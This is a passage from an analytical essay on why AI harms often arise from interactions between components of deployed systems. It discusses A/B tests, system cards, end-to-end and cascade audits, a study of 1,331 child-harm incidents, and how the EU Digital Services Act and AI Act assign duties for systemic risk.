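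The study had few participants and used an imaginary product, so it can't show how often context changes a verdict. But it identifies information that even a better text classifier couldn't get from the text alone. A better report could warn users that the classifier doesn't account for relationships or the number of senders, which might stop a platform from relying on it to detect coordinated harassment.

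Sometimes the data exists but another organisation has it. In Kelley and colleagues' workshops, child-safety experts said that hotlines, police and companies have long had difficulty sharing hash lists, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Experts on scams wanted banks, telephone companies and platforms to share what they know. In a scam, the platform might see only a friendly chat and the bank only an ordinary transfer. More detailed reports on the platform's model wouldn't reveal the scam, because the bank has the other half of the evidence.

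### No authority to stop a launch

There is less evidence about practitioners' authority. None of these studies measured how often staff tried and failed to stop a launch, but the interviews describe people who were unsure whether they had any say. One of Widder and Nafus's participants had no working time set aside for responsible AI. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished the company had made it "possible to be involved".

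His case also shows that companies sometimes give up business for ethical reasons. That decision was up to executives, who may know less than the engineers about how a product can fail. At the streaming platform, too, teams asked for clearer guidance on who should make decisions about harm.

People without formal authority sometimes delay work they object to. A client asked one engineer's team to build software to track garment workers. The engineer watched the client's videos and realised that the system would record workers on a break as idle, in shifts that ran from six in the morning to nine at night. The team kept putting the project off until the client went elsewhere. Delay can work when nobody on the team wants the contract, but it is unlikely to stop a launch that the whole company is waiting for.

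A good report on a model can be useful to someone with the authority to act on it, but for an engineer who can't delay the launch, it is mainly a record that somebody raised the problem. Ashar and colleagues say that the impact assessments led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search, and helped teams add safeguards against unintended amplification.

### Companies that own the whole pipeline

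A company that controls every component can get around several of these limits by running experiments on real users (A/B tests), like the one on copied videos. It doesn't need to understand how the models interact, because the results include the effects of their interactions. If the newspaper had owned its toxicity model, it could have tried the update on 1% of comments, seen the number of hidden comments jump, and changed the threshold before applying it to the rest. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues count such tests, staged releases and control over versions among the main advantages of an integrated company.

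Some participants in the workshops on the imaginary keyboard expected warnings to help people who were angry or hadn't realised that their words were hurtful. Others feared that a warning would encourage determined abusers. Twitter tested a real warning, and Warner and colleagues cite an evaluation in which people deleted 9% of the offensive tweets that triggered it and revised another 22%. Outsiders couldn't have learned this by debating the idea. The figures cover only a short period, and an average can't rule out that some people became more abusive.

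A platform's size matters as well as ownership, because serious harms may be rare. Suppose an update doubles wrongful bans from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users a month. If the company tests it with 100,000 users on each version, it would expect 10 wrongful bans a month under the old version and 20 under the new one. A gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten even if the update had no effect. With a million users on each version, the company would expect 100 and 200, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. A large platform can easily run the larger test, but a small one may not have enough users.

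The company must also decide to count wrongful bans and work out which ones they are. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues argue that an integrated company can repair a fault more easily than a chain of separate firms can, but has little incentive to admit the fault or compensate anyone. They argue that it will probably fix first whatever matters most to its business. Although the teams at the streaming platform all worked for one company, many lacked the measures, data or time to find out whether their systems were doing harm.

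## Assessing whole systems in practice and in law

Practitioners who see only one component depend on somebody else to test how it works with the rest. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from testing models one at a time. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can answer a safety question about a model, with a few exceptions, without knowing where people will use it. Their main example is the phishing email, which often just mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open a malicious attachment that the model never sees. To refuse all phishing, the model would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails.

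Their argument is mainly about misuse, though they think it also applies, less strongly, to bias and accidents. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse imagery. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has agreed. A model can still refuse to make any intimate images, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be far too restrictive.

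O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. There are good practical reasons to test models. A tester can put the same 10,000 prompts to every version and compare the answers. Tests can find a fault before release, before it has harmed anyone. If 200 products use the model, one repair reaches all of them, including products from small companies that could not have found the fault themselves.

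A shared repair can also cause problems in all 200 products, so someone still has to check what it does in each one. In the earlier example of entanglement, developers corrected a toxicity classifier's scores, and a platform that kept its old threshold began deleting more harmless posts.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and training models for safety is useful. The two sides still dispute how much harm such work can prevent, which is partly a question of fact.

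### What 1,331 incidents suggest

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or credibly might have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two smaller databases. The cases range from fake nude pictures of schoolgirls to a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus. For each case, two researchers independently coded the harm and one "primary failure mode", the cause most directly involved. They then settled disagreements by discussion.

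| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| Model behaviour and technical failure | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that model-level evaluations are necessary but can't by themselves anticipate the most commonly reported harms. They do not estimate how many incidents these evaluations could have caught. The nearest figure is the 15% in the third row, but it is a poor guide because the categories describe causes, not what a test could have found.

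For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers coded this as a deployment failure, but a tester who told the model that the user was 13 might have found the problem before launch. They coded the fake nude pictures at a Spanish school as misuse, although an image model that refused such requests would have prevented them. The opposite error is also possible. When a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, they coded a reliability failure, but armed police handcuffed a student because nobody had to check the alarm first.

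Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, and the researchers put at least 316 of these outside the model-behaviour group. If better model tests could have prevented all 316 as well as the 196 model failures, they would have prevented 512 incidents, or 38%. This estimate is generous to model tests because some offenders use models without safeguards and some cases concern the distribution of images, but it also leaves out cases like Snap's. The study is therefore good evidence that model tests are not enough, but weak evidence for any particular estimate of how much they miss.

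Coding only the most direct cause also favours whatever went wrong last, often a decision about how to use a model. Before discussion, the coders' agreement on causes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions. The databases rely mainly on English-language reports and miss harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. Those harms would be especially hard to find by testing one answer at a time.

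### System cards

Meta introduced system cards in February 2022 to describe whole AI systems to experts and ordinary users. *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that model cards were not enough because the same kind of image classifier can flag harmful posts in one system and choose recommendations in another. AI developers now also use "system card" for a different kind of document, the safety report on a new language model.

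*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, explains how to make a system card. The team making the card draws a diagram of the system's components and describes the system's purpose. It links each model to its model card and summarises the performance of other parts, such as human review. It then shows step by step how the system handles a real input, and may let readers change that input to see what happens.

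Meta's first card covered how Instagram ranks its feed. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Meta would publish 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram. Fourteen were for Facebook and covered subjects such as its feed, notifications and comments.

Experts have to write much of each card by hand and revise it whenever a team replaces or retrains a model. Meta's overview page for the cards, *Our approach to explaining ranking*, has an update date of 31 December 2023, though individual cards may be newer. X changed a single ranking weight at least four times between August and December 2026, so a detailed card could become outdated within weeks. Procope and colleagues also warn that too much detail could help attackers, and suggest giving different readers different levels of access.

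They report no test of whether the cards help anyone find a fault. A card could solve a real problem by showing the developers of a toxicity classifier which teams use its scores, but it would not show how often those teams' decisions harm people. *Behind the Feed* (2026) examined 210 notices, explanations and controls that six large platforms show their users. These were common, but users had limited means to verify or contest the decisions behind them, especially decisions about ranking.

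### Testing the whole pipeline

In an end-to-end test, a team runs realistic posts, queries or accounts through a copy of the live pipeline, from the first component to the last, and compares the final output with the known correct outcome. When a result is wrong, the team replaces one component's output with the correct one and reruns the case. If the result is now right, that component probably contributed to the fault.

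The team needs a working copy of the whole pipeline, including the human review steps, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten components that each have an old and a new version can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different pipelines. Testing six well-chosen pipelines is enough to try every combination of versions for every pair of components, but it could miss a fault that appears only when three particular versions are used together.

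A copy also has no real users, so it can't show whether people will follow a recommended account or stop reading. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues sort eight types of evaluation by whether they take place before or after release, use natural or artificial data, and involve insiders or outsiders. Benchmarks use artificial data before release, while A/B tests let a company's own staff study natural behaviour after release. The researchers conclude that no single type covers every fairness concern.

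An A/B test with four groups of users instead of two can also measure how two changes interact. In this invented example, each figure is the number of harmful posts per 1,000 posts viewed.

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking model | 10 | 8 |
| New ranking model | 11 | 15 |

The new filter alone removes 2 harmful posts, and the new ranking model alone adds 1. If these effects added up, the feed would have 9 harmful posts with both changes, but it has 15, so the interaction adds 6. The company could have approved each change after a separate test and still made the feed much worse. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the difference between two versions takes about four times as many users, so companies can't measure it for every pair of changes.

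Small effects can also add up over time. Suppose a platform makes ten updates in a year, and each raises people's exposure to harmful posts by 1%, too little for a short test to distinguish from chance. Together they raise it by about 10.5% (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105). To detect this, the company can keep a random group of users on the old system while everyone else gets the updates.

Twitter's 1% of accounts without a ranked feed was such a group, and it let researchers measure the effect of ranking as a whole years after the company introduced it. This is good evidence that the method works, but the comparison could not show which component was responsible. People in such a group also miss improvements. A company would normally have to give them urgent security fixes, and the two groups still see each other's posts, as they did at Twitter, so the comparison is less clean.

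Platforms already use live experiments and held-back groups, so neither is merely a proposal. Outsiders usually can't run them without the company's help.

### Tracing a decision

A log can help explain a single bad outcome. Each component records its input, version and output, and the action that followed, so an investigator can work backwards from the removed post or closed account. Meta said its engineers had traced the No Kings suspension in roughly this way, and their findings replaced the company's first explanation.

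Logging everything may cost too much. If 100 million people each open a feed ten times a day and the feed scores 1,000 posts each time, it produces a trillion scores a day. Keeping one in 1,000 would leave a billion, enough to study general patterns, but someone who complained about one missing post would almost certainly find no record of it. A platform could keep full logs of bans and removals, which are much rarer, and only a sample of ranking scores. The logs would also contain sensitive information about what people read.

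Even a complete log shows only what happened. To learn whether a different threshold would have saved an account, the company has to rerun the case with the old versions of its models.

Tracing is harder when the components belong to several companies. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe research on traceability and on records of how data moves between systems as promising. More broadly, they propose auditing the "cascade", their term for the cumulative effect of components acting on one another along a supply chain.

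One illustration involves a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside service then classifies all of this as a mental health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. A language model writes a reply that follows the plan, and the company files a formal report about a person who may only have had a stressful day.

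An audit of the language model might find nothing wrong, because the model responded sensibly to the plan, and an audit of the finished chatbot could reveal the overreaction without explaining it. Neumann and Singh suggest two ways for auditors to examine the steps in between.

In the component view, an auditor traces how each part changes the data or the behaviour of the next. A part can add information, alter how a model responds, bring in a user's history, block something or change how the result looks. In this example, the auditor could remove the old messages and check whether the outside service still found a crisis. In the stakeholder view, the auditor examines who controls each part and what they can see. The employer might control the database while another company runs the service that judges a crisis, and perhaps neither knows enough to predict the result.

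Cascade audits remain a proposal. Neumann and Singh give research directions but no finished procedure, and they have not tested whether such an audit finds faults that other audits miss. AI agents, which can choose their own tools while they work, would make auditing even harder, because an auditor may not know in advance which components an agent will use.

### The Digital Services Act

EU law already requires some assessment at the service level. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

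| Article | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess serious risks from the service's design, operation and use at least once a year, and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as testing and changing algorithms |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditors the access they need, and respond to their recommendations |
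| 40 | Give regulators data and explanations of how algorithms work, and give approved researchers data for studying serious risks |

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers risks involving illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, health, children and well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommenders, moderation and advertising systems, among other things, affect these risks. This duty suits interacting models well, since a platform can't meet it just by showing that one model, such as its spam classifier, is accurate.

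But the article does not explicitly require platforms to test these systems in combination. A company could cover ranking and moderation in separate chapters without examining how they interact. Platforms must publish their risk assessments and audits but may remove confidential material, and the published versions can have large gaps. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. An audit under Article 37 checks whether a platform has met its legal duties, which is different from running posts through the pipeline to look for faults.

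Article 40 may be more useful for studying interactions. Approved researchers could ask for samples of each stage's inputs and outputs, which would help with dead ends like those Bekavac and Mayer found in X's code. Access is not automatic, because platforms can ask the authorities to amend a request that would endanger security or expose trade secrets.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, on the companies that provide them. Article 53 requires documentation and a policy on copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" needed for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

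These duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, when Article 50's transparency rules also took effect. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so most duties for "high-risk" uses, such as certain hiring systems, will apply only from 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

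*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the effect of the amendments was mostly delay, but ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that they also extended the restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material. A ranking model or spam classifier is usually neither a general-purpose model nor on the high-risk list, so the duties for those two categories don't cover much of a feed's pipeline.

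In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The AI Act requires such a risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models and to have a significant effect on the EU market. On their reading, even a serious danger does not count if it is just as great in older models.

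Hacker and colleagues cite Chelli and colleagues, who measured how often language models make false statements and found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the newer GPT-4. If newer models make fewer false statements, it is hard to call the problem specific to them, even if more people believe what they write. The Digital Services Act can cover the same statements, however advanced the model is, once a very large search engine puts them above its results.

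The two laws also overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, says that when a very large platform builds a model into its service, regulators should presume that its work under the Digital Services Act fulfills the corresponding AI Act duties. This doesn't apply if there is a significant systemic risk that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues say this approach can work only if the platform examines how the model and the service change each other's risks. For Microsoft's search engine Bing, that means checking how people find and trust information through its chatbot as well as testing the chatbot's answers.

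### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues propose a broader account of systemic risk, based partly on studies of financial crises. They consider how many people a failure affects, whether it harms society beyond the sum of individual harms, whether it can be reversed, and whether it can spread unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise.

| Level | How the risk arises | Example |
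|---|---|---|
| Single-model | Many services depend on one model or platform | One biased language model affects hiring, lending and moderation |
| Multi-model | Several models fail together | Firms with similar models all react to a market shock in the same way |
| Model-platform | A platform spreads or reinforces a model's output | Grok's image tool on X |
| Model-institution | A public body or company builds a model into important decisions | Predictive policing sends officers back to places that police already watched heavily |

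The levels help identify what a test leaves out. Testing one model can find a bias at the first level, but finding shared failures at the second requires running several models on the same cases. Neither test measures how far a platform spreads the result. The levels can overlap. If three platforms use the same biased classifier and each reduces the reach of the same authors, the case fits both the first and third levels.

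The account is a way to classify risks and includes no measurements. Hacker and colleagues apply it to large-scale discrimination, false statements by language models and environmental damage, and conclude that all three can be systemic. They exclude isolated errors but give no numerical threshold at which many small errors become a systemic risk, so a regulator would have to choose one.

### Dividing the work between companies

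Any duty to assess a whole system must be assigned to someone, and the companies that supply the models are often not the ones that use them. In 2025, Raman and colleagues proposed dividing the work on fairness between providers, which make a general-purpose model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product, according to what each can know.

They would not require providers to remove all bias from a model, because the right behaviour depends on its use. A model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. They say providers should instead fund research into how biases survive further training, and disclose which deployers use their models and for what. If a fault appeared in one product, investigators could then find other products that use the same model.

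Deployers are closer to users, so Raman and colleagues would have them report how people use the product, how it personalises its answers and which social groups its users belong to. Deployers would also have to run several types of evaluation before and after launch. Data on social groups is needed to find unequal treatment, but collecting it can endanger people such as non-citizens. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest strictly limiting who can see it and letting companies give some information only to auditors and public agencies.

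This would help the newspaper whose supplier changed a toxicity model without notice, because the supplier would at least have a record of whom the change affected. The division is less helpful when a product combines models from two providers that don't know about each other. The deployer is then the only company that can run both models on the same posts, but it may be unable to inspect or fix either.

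A company such as Meta, which supplies models and builds them into its own platforms, would have both sets of duties. Smaller companies can also acquire both. According to Mills, a deployer that substantially changes another company's AI system, or adapts it for a high-risk use, takes on a provider's obligations under the AI Act.
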